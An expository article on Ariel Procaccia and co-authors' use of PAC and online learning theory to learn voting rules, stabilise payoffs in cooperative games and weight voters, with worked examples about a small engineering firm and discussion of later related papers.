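# Ariel Procaccia's learning-theoretic work on voting rules and cooperative games

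## The three problems and the ideas needed to follow them

Social choice theory studies how a group turns its members' preferences into a joint decision. Computational social choice, a branch of the field, also studies how much information and computing time the decision takes. Machine learning theory studies how many examples a procedure needs before its predictions are reliable. Between 2006 and 2018, the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia and several co-authors applied machine learning theory to three problems of collective choice: learning a voting rule from examples of its decisions, dividing a payoff when most of the relevant facts are missing, and deciding how much each voter's ballot should count.

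Procaccia is the Alfred and Rebecca Lin Professor of Computer Science at Harvard and works on computational social choice, AI and algorithmic fairness, according to Harvard SEAS's *Ariel Procaccia named ACM Fellow*. The voting-rule papers date from his doctoral years at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Jeffrey Rosenschein supervised him. The first was a 2006 workshop paper, *Automated Design of Voting Rules by Learning from Examples* (Procaccia, Zohar and Rosenschein). Conference papers followed in 2007, with Yoni Peleg as a fourth author, and in 2008. *The learnability of voting rules* (Procaccia, Zohar and colleagues, 2009) merged those two into a journal article. The other two lines of work came later, when Procaccia was at Carnegie Mellon. *Learning Cooperative Games* (Balcan, Procaccia and Zick, 2015) covered the division of payoffs and extended a 2006 paper in which Procaccia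 and Rosenschein had asked how many samples it takes to learn what each group of players is worth. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia, 2017), published at a conference in 2018, covered the weighting of voters.

A small engineering firm can have all three problems at once. Suppose that every quarter, each of its eleven engineers ranks the candidate prototypes, and the founder looks at the rankings and announces which prototype the firm will build. The founder's choices seem to follow some rule, but nobody has written it down. The firm has a file of old rankings and winners, and it wants a short formula that picks the same winners.

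The firm also has a bonus to divide among its engineers. It wants a division that gives no group of them a reason to leave and set up on their own. To find one, it would have to know what every possible group could earn alone, but nobody knows that for more than a handful of groups.

Finally, some engineers have repeatedly backed successes and others have repeatedly backed failures. The firm would like to give the successful ones more say. Haghtalab and colleagues have in mind cases like this, where the group can later measure how good a choice was, for instance by market share. Their proposal is much less useful to a group that votes on matters of taste.

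### Voting rules

A voting rule takes a preference profile, which is the list of all voters' rankings, and returns a winning alternative. A randomized voting rule instead returns each alternative's probability of winning. The number of voters is n and the number of alternatives is m. A scoring rule is a voting rule defined by a vector of m numbers in descending order. Each voter gives the first number of points to the alternative they rank first, the second number to the one they rank second, and so on, and the alternative with the most points wins. Three scoring rules come up often. Plurality uses (1, 0, …, 0), so only first places count. Borda uses (m−1, m−2, …, 0). Veto uses (1, …, 1, 0), so it elects the alternative that the fewest voters rank last.

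Suppose the eleven engineers rank three prototypes from best to worst. Two vote a > b > c, three vote a > c > b, four vote b > c > a, and two vote c > b > a.

| Rule | Vector | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 4 | 2 | a |
| Borda | (2, 1, 0) | 10 | 12 | 11 | b |
| Veto | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 8 | 9 | c |

Every row has the same ballots but a different winner, because the vector is different. The vector also determines the rule's general properties. In the 2006 paper, Procaccia and colleagues compared the three rules on several criteria. Plurality always elects an alternative that more than half the voters put first, but Borda and veto can fail to. They also compared how well the outcome survives a random fault in the ballots. In the worst case, plurality and veto keep the same winner with probability at least (m−2)/(m−1),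 while Borda does so with probability at most 1/m. With ten alternatives, that is at least 8/9 for plurality and veto and at most 1/10 for Borda.

Another approach is to compare alternatives in pairs instead of assigning points. Prototype b beats a if more than half the voters rank b above a. In the example, b beats both a and c by 6 to 5. This makes b the Condorcet winner, the alternative that beats every other one in a pairwise majority contest. Plurality, the most common rule in real elections, picked a, which loses both of its pairwise contests.

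A Condorcet winner need not exist. If the two engineers who voted c, b, a switch to c, a, b, then a beats b by 7 to 4, b beats c by 6 to 5, and c beats a by 6 to 5. Each engineer's ranking is still consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. This can happen because a different set of engineers makes up the majority in each contest. Any rule based on pairwise contests therefore needs another way to choose a winner when there is a cycle.

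### Cooperative games and the core

The bonus problem belongs to cooperative game theory. A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that gives a value to every coalition (subset of players). The usual question is how to divide v(N), the value all the players produce together.

Suppose three of the engineers, Ada, Ben and Chen, could each earn $10,000 alone. Ada and Ben could earn $70,000 as a pair, Ada and Chen $50,000, and Ben and Chen $40,000. All three together earn $90,000. An equal split of $30,000 each is unstable because Ada and Ben would receive $60,000 between them but could earn $70,000 by leaving. A split of $45,000 for Ada, $30,000 for Ben and $15,000 for Chen is stable. The three pairs then receive $75,000, $60,000 and $45,000 respectively, each more than the pair could earn by itself.

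The core is the set of all divisions that pass this test. A payoff vector x is in the core if the payments add up to v(N) and, for every coalition S, the members of S together receive at least v(S). The core can be empty. It would be empty if the three engineers together earned only 75, because adding the conditions for the three pairs counts each engineer twice, so twice the total must be at least 70 + 50 + 40 = 160, and the total must be at least 80.

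A game with three players has seven non-empty coalitions to check, and one with thirty has more than a billion. Someone has to find out what all those coalitions are worth before computing anything. Balcan and colleagues regard the lack of this information as a bigger obstacle to using such solutions in practice than the computing time.

### Learning from a fixed distribution

Probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning, is a standard theory of how to infer a function from examples. In the firm's case the unknown function, called the target, is the founder's rule. The theory assumes the target belongs to a known class of functions, such as the scoring rules. It also assumes a fixed probability distribution D over the possible inputs, here the preference profiles. D can be any distribution, and the learner does not know it. The learner receives s samples, each a profile drawn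 independently from D and paired with its winner under the target, and must output a function from the class.

The error of that output is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a new profile drawn from D. The accuracy parameter ε is the largest error the firm will accept. The confidence parameter δ is the largest probability it will accept of exceeding that error. The firm has to allow some chance of failure because the samples might, by bad luck, all look alike. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the firm wants to be at least 99% sure that its formula picks the wrong winner in at most 5% of cases. The sample complexity is the number of samples needed to achieve this.

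The guarantee applies only to profiles drawn from D. A formula that passes may be wrong on every profile of some rare kind, and the guarantee no longer holds if the engineers start voting in a new pattern.

The learning recipe is almost embarrassingly simple: find any function in the class that fits all the samples. A short calculation shows why it works when the class is finite. Call a function bad if its error is above ε. A given bad function agrees with the target on one random sample with probability below 1−ε, and on all s of them with probability below (1−ε)^s, which is at most e^(−εs). If the class contains K functions, the chance that even one bad function survives is below K·e^(−εs). Setting this to δ and solving gives

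s = (1/ε) · ln(K/δ).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that comes to 231 samples for a class of 1,000 functions and 369 for a class of a million. Making the class a thousand times larger adds 138 samples.

The calculation also shows why the learner needs a restricted class. Balcan and colleagues point to the function that matches every sample but is useless for prediction because it returns zero everywhere else. If the class contains every possible function, a perfect fit to the samples is no evidence that a function will predict well on new inputs.

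### Measuring how rich a class is

Counting functions is a crude measure, and the formula above gives no bound for an infinite class. A better measure is how many different patterns of answers the class can produce on a given set of inputs.

In a simpler decision, the eleven engineers vote yes or no on a purchase. One class of rules is the quotas, which approve the purchase if at least k engineers vote yes, for some unknown k. If the firm learns that four yes votes were enough, it also knows that eight would be enough, because no quota approves at four and rejects at eight. A larger class contains every rule that maps the number of yes votes, from 0 to 11, to a decision, including absurd rules that approve at four and reject at eight. With this class, someone could learn the outcome for eleven of the twelve possible counts and still know nothing about the twelfth.

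A class of functions shatters a set of inputs if it contains two functions f and g that disagree on every input in the set and, for every subset of those inputs, also contains a function that agrees with f on the subset and with g on the rest. The generalized dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. It is 1 for the quotas and 12 for the unrestricted rules. A class that shatters d inputs must contain at least 2^d functions, one for each subset, so the dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions in the class.

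For functions with yes/no values, the generalized dimension equals the better-known VC dimension. Balcan and colleagues allow coalition values to be any real number, so they use a related measure, the pseudo-dimension, which is based on whether each value falls above or below some threshold.

The dimension d bounds the sample complexity from both sides. Procaccia and colleagues use two general results to this effect. Any procedure that fits the samples succeeds once s reaches

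(1/ε) · ((σ₁ + σ₂ + 3) · d · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the lengths of the written descriptions of an input and an output. In the other direction, when d is at least 8, ε at most 1/8 and δ below 1/4, every learner needs at least d/(16ε) samples, however clever it is. A class of dimension 1,000 thus takes at least 1,250 samples at ε = 0.05. There is no way round the lower bound, because on a shattered set the answers already seen are compatible with every pattern of answers on the rest.

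### Learning against an adversary

A fixed distribution is a reasonable assumption for a file of old decisions but a poor one for the firm's third problem. Markets shift, competitors react, and an engineer who was right about last year's products may be wrong about next year's.

Online learning drops the assumption. It describes a game of T rounds between a learner and an adversary. In each round, the learner chooses one of n experts, possibly at random, and the adversary assigns each expert a loss from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The learner then gets some information about the losses before the next round. With full information, it sees enough to work out every expert's loss. With partial information, it sees only the loss from its own choice, as when the firm builds one prototype and never learns how the others would have sold. The model uses an adversary so that the guarantee holds for any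 sequence of events, not because markets are thought to be hostile.

The adversary can make every expert fail in every round, so no learner can guarantee a small total loss. The learner is instead judged by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the single best expert over the whole period. Haghtalab and colleagues treat voters as the experts. If the firm's total loss over 100 rounds is 38 and following its best engineer throughout would have given a loss of 30, its regret is 8, or 0.08 a round. A no-regret procedure is one whose average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Regret that grows like the square root of T meets this standard. For example, a regret of 10 after 100 rounds averages 0.1 a round, and a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds averages 0.01. Because regret is measured relative to the best expert, a firm whose engineers all judge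 badly can have low regret and still suffer large losses.

Randomness matters more here than in PAC learning. If a learner chooses between two experts by a predictable method, the adversary can give a loss of 1 to whichever expert the learner is about to pick and 0 to the other. After T rounds the learner has lost T. The two experts' losses add up to T, so the better one has lost at most T/2, and the regret is at least T/2. If the learner picks at random, the adversary can't be sure which expert it will pick.

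### What counts as efficient

A procedure is efficient if its running time and the number of samples it uses grow at most polynomially in the size of the problem, which for a PAC learner includes 1/ε and 1/δ. The two requirements are separate, because a class of low dimension may need only a few hundred samples while finding a function that fits them takes an infeasibly long search.

NP-hardness is the usual evidence that a search of this kind is unavoidable. The class P contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, where the input is a list of conditions with three options each, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false meets them all. Checking an assignment is quick, but nobody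 knows a polynomial-time way to find one. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. So if fitting a class of functions to samples is NP-hard, no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP, which few researchers believe. Many NP-hard problems are still manageable on the instances that turn up in practice. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. NP-hardness results still stand because P versus NP remains open, as Cook (2026) noted in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

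Learners work from random samples, so hardness results about learning often rely on the assumption that NP ≠ RP, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. RP is the class of yes/no problems that have a fast randomized algorithm with one-sided error. The algorithm always answers "no" when the correct answer is no, and answers "yes" at least half the time when it is yes. Running the algorithm twenty times cuts the chance of missing a "yes" to below one in a million.

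If D gives each of s samples probability 1/s, any function with error below 1/s must be correct on all of them. Given this D and error bound, an efficient PAC learner that must output a function from the class would, with high probability, find one that fits all the samples whenever one exists. If that fitting problem is NP-hard, the learner would give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP would equal RP.

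## Inferring a voting rule from examples of its decisions

In Procaccia and colleagues' model, a designer has a voting rule in mind and can name the winner for any preference profile, perhaps after a lot of work, but has no formula for the rule. The learner draws profiles from a fixed distribution, asks the designer for the winner of each, and returns a concise rule that fits the answers. The designer can choose a distribution that concentrates on the kinds of profile likely to come up. Answering each question takes effort, so the aim is to ask few of them.

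PAC learning requires a known class of rules, and Procaccia and colleagues considered two such classes, scoring rules and voting trees. Procaccia, Zohar and Rosenschein (2008) noted in *Automated Design of Scoring Rules by Learning from Examples* that the two are practically disjoint. Scoring rules are much easier to learn than voting trees.

### Fitting a scoring rule

The unknowns in a scoring rule are its m point values, α₁ to αₘ. Each alternative's score is a sum of multiples of these values, so a vote that b won gives one linear inequality for each loser, requiring b to score at least as much as that loser. Finding point values that satisfy all the inequalities is a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

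Procaccia and colleagues break ties in favour of the alternative with more first places, then more second places, and so on. If a loser would have won a tie, the winner must have scored strictly more, so the program requires a lead of at least one point. This requirement doesn't exclude any scoring rule, because multiplying all the point values by the same number turns fractions into whole numbers without changing any winner.

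With three alternatives there is really only one unknown. Adding a constant to all the point values doesn't change the winner either, so (1, x, 0), with x between 0 and 1, covers every scoring rule except the one that gives all positions equal points. Suppose the designer judges two profiles of five voters:

| Profile | Ballots | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Winner | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
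| A | 3 voters a > b > c, 2 voters b > c > a | 3 | 2 + 3x | 2x | b | x > 1/3 |
| B | 3 voters a > b > c, 2 voters c > b > a | 3 | 5x | 2 | a | x ≤ 3/5 |

In profile A, a has more first places than b and would win a tie, so b needs a strictly higher score. In profile B, a would also win a tie, so equality is allowed. These two answers exclude plurality (x = 0) and veto (x = 1). Borda (x = 1/2) is consistent with both, and the program could return it as (2, 1, 0). It could also return (5, 2, 0), which fits too, and only more samples can distinguish the two. If the program has no solution, the designer's rule is not a scoring rule.

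### How many examples it takes

The generalized dimension of the scoring rules is at most m. The proof uses the fact that among any m+1 vectors with m entries each, one is a weighted sum of the others.

Suppose the scoring rules shattered m+1 profiles, and let h and g be the two functions that disagree on all of them. For each profile, count the voters who rank h's winner first and subtract those who rank g's winner first, then do the same for every other position. The dot product of these m differences with a rule's point values is the lead of h's winner over g's under that rule.

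One of these vectors, belonging to some profile P, is a weighted sum of the others. If a scoring rule elects h's winner wherever the weight is positive and g's winner wherever it is negative, every term in the sum is at least zero, so h's winner scores at least as much as g's on P. If h's winner would win a tie on P, the rule cannot elect g's winner there. If g's winner would win the tie, the same argument works with all the choices reversed. Either way, some combination of h's and g's winners is impossible, which contradicts the assumption. Xia (2025), in *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting*, later proved a bound of m−1 for scoring rules that report ties instead of breaking them.

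The dimension is also at least m−3 when there are at least four voters and four alternatives. All voters but one rank the alternatives in the same order, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The last voter puts x₂ in some position l and x₁ directly below it. If first and second place earn equal points, and third place at most half as many, only x₁ or x₂ can win, and the last ballot decides between them. x₂ wins if position l earns more points than the next position. Otherwise the two tie, and x₁ wins because more voters rank it first. There is one such profile for each l from 3 to m−1, and a scoring rule can let the points drop or stay level after each of these positions independently, so every combination of winners across the profiles is possible.

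With 5 alternatives and 9 voters, a ranking takes 7 bits to write down, a profile 63 and a winner 3. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the general bound then asks for

10 · ((63 + 3 + 3) · 5 · ln 2 + ln 20) ≈ 2,420 examples,

out of about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible profiles. That is sufficient but probably far more than necessary. Procaccia and colleagues also show that there are at most (3n)^(m²) distinct scoring rules, since many vectors define the same rule. Putting that count into the simple formula for finite classes gives about 850 examples. The lower bound is weaker still: with 11 alternatives, it rules out only learners that use fewer than 5 examples at the same ε.

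For the engineering firm, with eleven voters and three prototypes, the counting bound is about 345 examples. At one vote a quarter, collecting that many would take about 86 years. The bound's guarantee won't cover the firm's file of old votes, so the founder would have to judge hypothetical profiles, which is closer to what Procaccia and colleagues had in mind.

### Voting trees

A voting tree is a knockout schedule. Alternatives are placed at the leaves, neighbours meet in pairwise majority contests, and the alternative that reaches the root wins. An alternative may occupy several leaves or none. The schedule matters when the majority's preferences form a cycle, such as when a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. If a and b meet first and the winner faces c, c is elected. Starting with b and c elects a, and starting with a and c elects b.

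Voting trees of unlimited size have a dimension exponential in m. The proof uses two special alternatives, a and b, and r pairs of others. In each pair, b beats one member and loses to the other, so there are 2^r possible tables of results. A tree can recognise any single table by making b play, in separate contests, the member of each pair that b beats in that table. With any other table, b loses at least one of these contests to an alternative that can stop b further up the tree. The survivor then plays a, which loses to b but beats all the rest, so the tree elects b for the chosen table and a for every other. Joining several of these trees into one makes b win on any desired set of tables, so voting trees shatter the full set of 2^r tables.

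With 42 alternatives there are 20 pairs, so the dimension is at least 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and every learner needs at least 655,360 examples at ε = 0.1. But this argument uses very large trees. Each recogniser has 41 leaves, so picking out half the tables takes a tree with more than 21 million leaves.

Procaccia and colleagues therefore also considered trees with at most k leaves, whose dimension is only O(k log m). There are at most k · m^k · C such trees, where C is the number of shapes a binary tree with k leaves can have, and the dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of trees. With 42 alternatives and 42 leaves, which is enough for an ordinary knockout in which every alternative plays, this bound is about 305. By the finite-class formula, about 2,140 examples are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

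Even if the learner knows the tree's shape and some of its labels, deciding whether any labelling of the remaining leaves fits the samples is NP-complete. Procaccia and colleagues proved this by encoding 3-SAT in a tree, then tested how hard the problem is in practice. They labelled trees of 4 to 64 leaves at random from 32 alternatives, worked out the winners for 20 random tables of pairwise results, and timed a standard solver searching for a labelling that fit. Balanced trees were hard, but trees in which the reigning winner meets one newcomer at a time were far easier, even though the trees in the NP-completeness proof have almost that shape.

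### When the designer's rule is outside the family

All these guarantees assume that the designer's rule belongs to the family. To see how bad the results can be when it doesn't, Procaccia and colleagues invented "flipped veto", a valid but very poor voting rule in which each voter gives a point to the alternative they rank last and the alternative with the most points wins.

No scoring rule agrees with flipped veto on more than 1/m of all profiles. If the two agree on a winner w, swapping w with another alternative on every ballot that doesn't rank w last makes them disagree. Flipped veto still elects w, which keeps all its last places, but the scoring rule now elects the other alternative, which has taken w's positions on those ballots. There are m−1 alternatives to swap with, and no two agreements lead to the same disagreement, so disagreements outnumber agreements by at least m−1 to one.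 With ten alternatives, any scoring rule disagrees with flipped veto on at least 90% of profiles.

A more general theorem covers any family of voting rules whose size is at most exponential in n and m, such as the scoring rules or the small voting trees. When n and m are large enough, almost no voting rule agrees with any member of the family on more than about half of all profiles. The proof is by counting. The firm's eleven engineers can produce 6¹¹ = 362,797,056 profiles of three prototypes, so there are 3 to the power of 362,797,056 voting rules. At most 46 trillion of them are scoring rules, and each agrees with only a tiny fraction of the rest on more than about half of the profiles.

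This result is much less damaging to the approach than it sounds, because "almost all voting rules" means almost all functions from profiles to winners, and a typical function chooses its winners as if at random. It might elect a, then switch to c because two voters with different rankings exchanged ballots, and nobody has a rule like that in mind. Such a function agrees with any given scoring rule on about 1/m of profiles by chance. A standard probability bound shows that in large elections even the best scoring rule does hardly better, so the figure of one half is generous. The theorem also counts every profile equally, and Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences usually aren't uniform.

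The theorem does not settle whether scoring rules or small trees can approximate the rules people use or propose, such as Copeland's, which elects the alternative that wins the most pairwise contests. A learner can still look for the best approximation in the chosen family. According to Procaccia and colleagues, this requires at most polynomially more examples, but the computation is harder.

### A designer who doesn't know the rule

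Procaccia and colleagues argue that a designer can use a scoring rule without knowing it, in response to the objection that such a designer would already know the rule and its points. Scoring rules are exactly the rules that treat all voters alike, treat all alternatives alike, and are consistent, which means that if two separate groups both elect an alternative, so does the combined group. A designer who follows these three principles is therefore using a scoring rule. They make a similar case for voting trees. With up to seven alternatives, some elaborate tree reproduces Copeland's rule, which few people would guess.

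The reply is mathematically neat but psychologically doubtful, because consistency relates electorates of different sizes. A designer who judges only profiles of nine voters never has to think about consistency, and someone judging case by case could easily violate it.

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, have a more believable designer: a policy maker, such as a public health official during the Covid-19 pandemic, whose decisions reflect some view of fairness that nobody has written down. Their data are utilities, meaning numbers for how much each of n people benefits from a policy. The function to learn is a weighted power mean,

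M(u) = (w₁u₁^p + … + wₙuₙ^p)^(1/p),

where the weights w add up to 1 and the exponent p sets how much inequality matters. At p = 1 it is the average benefit. As p approaches 0 it becomes a weighted product, and as p falls towards minus infinity only the worst-off person counts.

Comparisons between policies narrow down p much as election results narrowed down x. Suppose the policies affect two people with equal weights. A policy maker who prefers benefits of (4, 1) to (2, 2) must have p above 0, since at p = 0 both are worth 2. If the policy maker also prefers (4, 4) to (9, 1), then p is below 1/2.

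The number of comparisons needed grows only like log n when the weights are known, but like n log n when they are unknown. For 18 people, the VC dimension is at most 10 with known weights and at most 608 with unknown weights. If a quarter of the comparisons are wrong at random, the bound on the number of examples needed roughly quadruples.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested a fitting algorithm with utility functions that earlier researchers had estimated for 18 donors, volunteers, staff and recipients of a US food-donation service. They chose the exponent and weights themselves and used them to generate noisy judgments. The algorithm came closer to the true weights as the data grew and the noise fell, although it recovered the exponent less reliably from comparisons than from numerical welfare values. This is a fair test of the algorithm, but it doesn't show how the service itself views fairness.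 In practice, someone would also have to estimate everyone's utilities first, and the theory doesn't account for errors in those estimates.

### Stating axioms instead

Another objection is that a designer could list the properties the rule must have, which social choice theorists call axioms. Procaccia and colleagues answer that this would require a universal formal language for such properties, which is hard to imagine anyone creating. Examples are easier to give, but they can't express every property. In 2008 Procaccia and colleagues pointed out that some properties, such as being hard to manipulate, don't determine the winner on any particular profile.

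Xia has since built something like that language for elections that choose a committee. His framework describes both rules and axioms by where a profile lies relative to a set of hyperplanes. It is equivalent to a version of the generalized scoring rules that Procaccia and colleagues had suggested studying next. The framework treats an axiom as a function that takes a profile and returns all the committees that satisfy the axiom, so a learner can try to infer axioms from examples too.

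The number of examples needed depends greatly on how general the class of rules is. Suppose voters choose a committee of 3 from 10 alternatives. In a Thiele method, a voter's contribution to a committee's score depends only on how many of its members the voter approves of, and the class of these methods has dimension about 3. For rules that score a committee by its members' positions in each voter's ranking, the dimension is 118 or 119. If the score can depend in any way on the committee and on which alternatives the voter approves of, the dimension exceeds 121,000. According to *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026), Caragiannis and Fehrs showed in 2022 that several classes of committee rules need only polynomially many samples.

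Axioms are harder to learn from examples. Xia considers a broad class of proportionality axioms, which protect groups of voters that are large enough to deserve seats. The dimension is doubly exponential in m even if the axioms must treat all alternatives alike, and it is at least 890,000 with 5 alternatives. It becomes polynomial if the axiom is fixed and the learner only has to find out how strictly to apply it. For one such axiom, a committee version of the core, the bound is 84 with 5 alternatives and 2 seats. So a designer can use examples to convey how strictly to apply an axiom, but would do better to state the axiom itself in words.

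Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, used a computer to generate the examples. For each of many thousands of simulated profiles, they searched all possible committees for the one that violated the fewest of 13 axioms, then trained neural networks to predict it. With 7 alternatives, the learned rule violated an axiom 1.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.1% for the committee version of Borda, 23.7% for random committees, and 0.9% for the best possible choice.

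The network's lead over Borda is small and depends on one axiom, without which Borda would have had the lower average. That axiom requires electing a Condorcet committee, whose members each beat every candidate outside it. The network failed to do so in 1.5% of cases, and Borda failed in 12.5%.

### Neural networks as voting rules

In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) return to the original task of copying a rule from examples, but use a neural network instead of a linear program. They represent an election as a graph that links every voter to every candidate and labels each link with the voter's score for that candidate. This design guarantees that the network treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. They trained it on elections with up to 50 voters and 10 candidates and tested it on elections with 100 voters and 20 candidates.

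| Rule to copy | Share of winners predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Borda | 100% |
| Plurality | 92% |
| Copeland | 78% |
| Maximin | 70% |
| Single transferable vote | 49% |

Maximin elects the candidate whose worst pairwise result is least bad, and the single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. A scoring rule can't represent either exactly, so the network is meant to do something the linear program can't. The network has no obvious advantage in learning scoring rules, since its smaller version has about 100,000 parameters and a scoring rule for 20 candidates has 20.

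Li and colleagues wrongly cite the 2009 paper as proof that traditional voting rules are PAC-learnable with neural networks. For large voting trees, Procaccia and colleagues proved the opposite. The paper doesn't mention neural networks, and the closest it comes is a remark that Winnow, an older algorithm for learning linear threshold functions, might speed up the fitting.

The difference matters because a network can predict a rule's winners accurately and still violate the axioms that define the rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes an audit by Hornischer and Terzopoulou in which this happened often, particularly on profiles unlike the training data. The PAC guarantee doesn't prevent this, since it doesn't cover rare profiles. The 2009 method avoids much of the problem by returning a member of the family. A learned scoring rule may elect the wrong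 prototype on an unusual profile, but because it is still a scoring rule, it treats all engineers alike and all prototypes alike.

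## Dividing a payoff when only some coalition values are known

The firm's eleven engineers can form 2,047 non-empty coalitions, but the firm knows the values of only a few. Balcan and colleagues proposed that a firm with so little information look for a division of the payoff that most coalitions would accept.

The samples are coalitions paired with their values, and the coalitions are drawn from a fixed, unknown distribution D, as in PAC learning. A payoff division x is ε-probably stable if, with probability at least 1−ε, a coalition S drawn from D receives at least its value v(S). An algorithm PAC stabilises a game if it finds such a division with probability at least 1−δ.

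That would be easy with unlimited money, since paying every player v(N) satisfies every coalition as long as extra members never lower a coalition's value. Balcan and colleagues therefore also limit the total. The algorithm may pay out at most v(N) if the core is non-empty, and otherwise at most the smallest total that would satisfy every coalition. The amount by which that smallest total exceeds v(N) is called the cost of stability. When Ada, Ben and Chen earn only $75,000 together, satisfying all three pairs takes $80,000, so the cost of stability is $5,000, which has to come from outside the game.

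### Satisfying the sampled coalitions

The procedure is a linear program, like the one for scoring rules. It minimises total pay, x₁ + … + xₙ, subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for each sampled coalition S, where x(S) is the combined pay of its members. The program for full stability has these constraints and many more, so its minimum total pay is at least as high.

A counting argument explains why satisfying the sample is usually enough. Suppose no coalition is worth more than $100,000, and round each payment up to a whole number of thousands, which can't break any constraint. Each player then has 101 possible payments, so there are 101ⁿ possible divisions. Call a division bad if a coalition drawn from D rejects it with probability above ε. The formula for finite classes says that no bad division is likely to survive

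(1/ε) · (n ln 101 + ln(1/δ))

samples. With 30 players, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 2,860 samples, compared with more than a billion coalitions. With the firm's eleven engineers it is about 1,110, more than half the number of coalitions, so the method saves little in small groups. Balcan and colleagues don't round. They treat the division as an unknown linear function, and the dimension of the class takes the place of the count.

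Suppose a game has three players, with v({1,2}) = 6, v({1,3}) = 5, v({2,3}) = 4, v(N) = 9 and each player alone worth 0. If the sample contains only the first two pairs, the program pays out 6 in total, for instance as (5, 1, 0). Players 2 and 3 then get 1 between them but could earn 4 by leaving. The division (4, 3, 2) is in the core, but the sample gives no reason to choose it over other divisions that satisfy the first two pairs. The program also leaves 3 of the 9 undistributed. Giving this to player 3 would produce a core division, (5, 1, 3), but giving it to player 1 would still leave players 2 and 3 with only 1 between them.

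The 2016 revision, which contains this method, has three errors. The printed program doesn't require payments to be at least zero (or at least what each player could earn alone). In the example, it could therefore pay (1011, −1005, −1006), which satisfies both sampled pairs with a total of −1,000, and the total could fall without limit. The theorem also limits total pay to the cost of stability, but the correct limit is v(N) plus the cost of stability. Its sample size depends only on ε and δ, but should also depend on the number of players.

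### Which coalitions the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers only coalitions that are likely under the distribution D. Balcan and colleagues point out that if every observed coalition had at most two members, the division is likely to be stable against pairs. They assume that past coalitions are a good guide to future ones.

This is a reasonable assumption about which teams will work together, but a doubtful one about which teams will leave. Groups leave because they are underpaid, not at random according to D, and the underpaid groups are the ones the method may have missed. With 30 players and a uniform D, a division that underpays 5% of coalitions gives more than 53 million of them a reason to leave.

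More samples can't turn this into a guarantee for every coalition. In *Statistical Cost Sharing*, Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017) studied how to divide a cost rather than a payoff, such as the battery power that several phone apps use together. They proved that no algorithm using polynomially many uniform samples can guarantee that every group's share is below twice its stand-alone cost by some fixed margin. This holds even for a well-behaved class of games whose core is never empty.

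### Stabilising a game without learning it

The 2015 conference version used a less direct method, first learning a game v* that matched the real one on most coalitions and then computing a division in the core of v*. That division satisfies every coalition to which v* assigns the correct value, so it is ε-probably stable for the real game. But v* may have an empty core when the real game doesn't, or it may assign the wrong value to the whole group.

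The same paper contained a hint that the detour was unnecessary. In a simple game, every coalition either wins (value 1) or loses (value 0). Balcan and colleagues cite Procaccia and Rosenschein's 2006 result that learning simple games takes exponentially many samples. No coalition with exactly half the players contains another of that size, so any pattern of wins and losses among these coalitions is possible, even in games where adding members never turns a win into a loss. With 30 players there are 155,117,520 such coalitions, so any learner needs more than 90 million samples at ε = 0.05.

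Stabilising the same game takes very few samples. The core is non-empty only if some player belongs to every winning coalition, and giving that player the whole payoff is then stable. So the algorithm can look for a player who belongs to every winning coalition in the sample. If there is no such player, the core is empty. With only 30 candidates, the finite-class formula gives 161 samples for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

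The 2016 revision proved that every game can be stabilised, whether or not it is learnable, although its abstract still describes the result as being about learnable games. Balkanski and colleagues independently found the same direct method for games with a non-empty core. The sample size it needs grows linearly with n.

They also proved a bound that grows only with log n, for a weaker guarantee that lets each group's share exceed its stand-alone cost by a small percentage. The bound has very large constants. With 30 players, a 10% reduction in the shares being tested, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and a most expensive coalition that costs ten times as much as the cheapest, it gives a sample size of about 1.8 billion. This exceeds the number of coalitions, so the bound is useful only for much larger games.

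### Which games can be learned

A firm that wants to predict what an unseen team would earn still has to learn the game. Balcan and colleagues worked out when this is possible for several standard classes of games. Their negative results rely on standard assumptions such as NP ≠ RP.

| Class of games | Value of a coalition | Efficiently learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold task | Payoff of the best task that its members' combined weight can complete | Yes |
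| Induced subgraph | Sum of a weight for each pair of members | Yes |
| Network flow | Largest flow through the pipes its members own | Only if each sample is a single path |
| k-vector weighted voting, k ≥ 2 | 1 if it meets the quota in all k weighted votes, otherwise 0 | No |
| MC-net | Sum of the values of all rules that apply to it | No |

The first two classes are learnable because their samples give linear conditions. An induced subgraph game with eleven players has 55 unknown pair weights, and each sample gives one linear equation in them. In a threshold task game, each sampled coalition has enough weight for the task it completed but not for the next one up. With k tasks and n players, the pseudo-dimension is below (k+1)(n+2), which is 52 for three tasks and eleven players.

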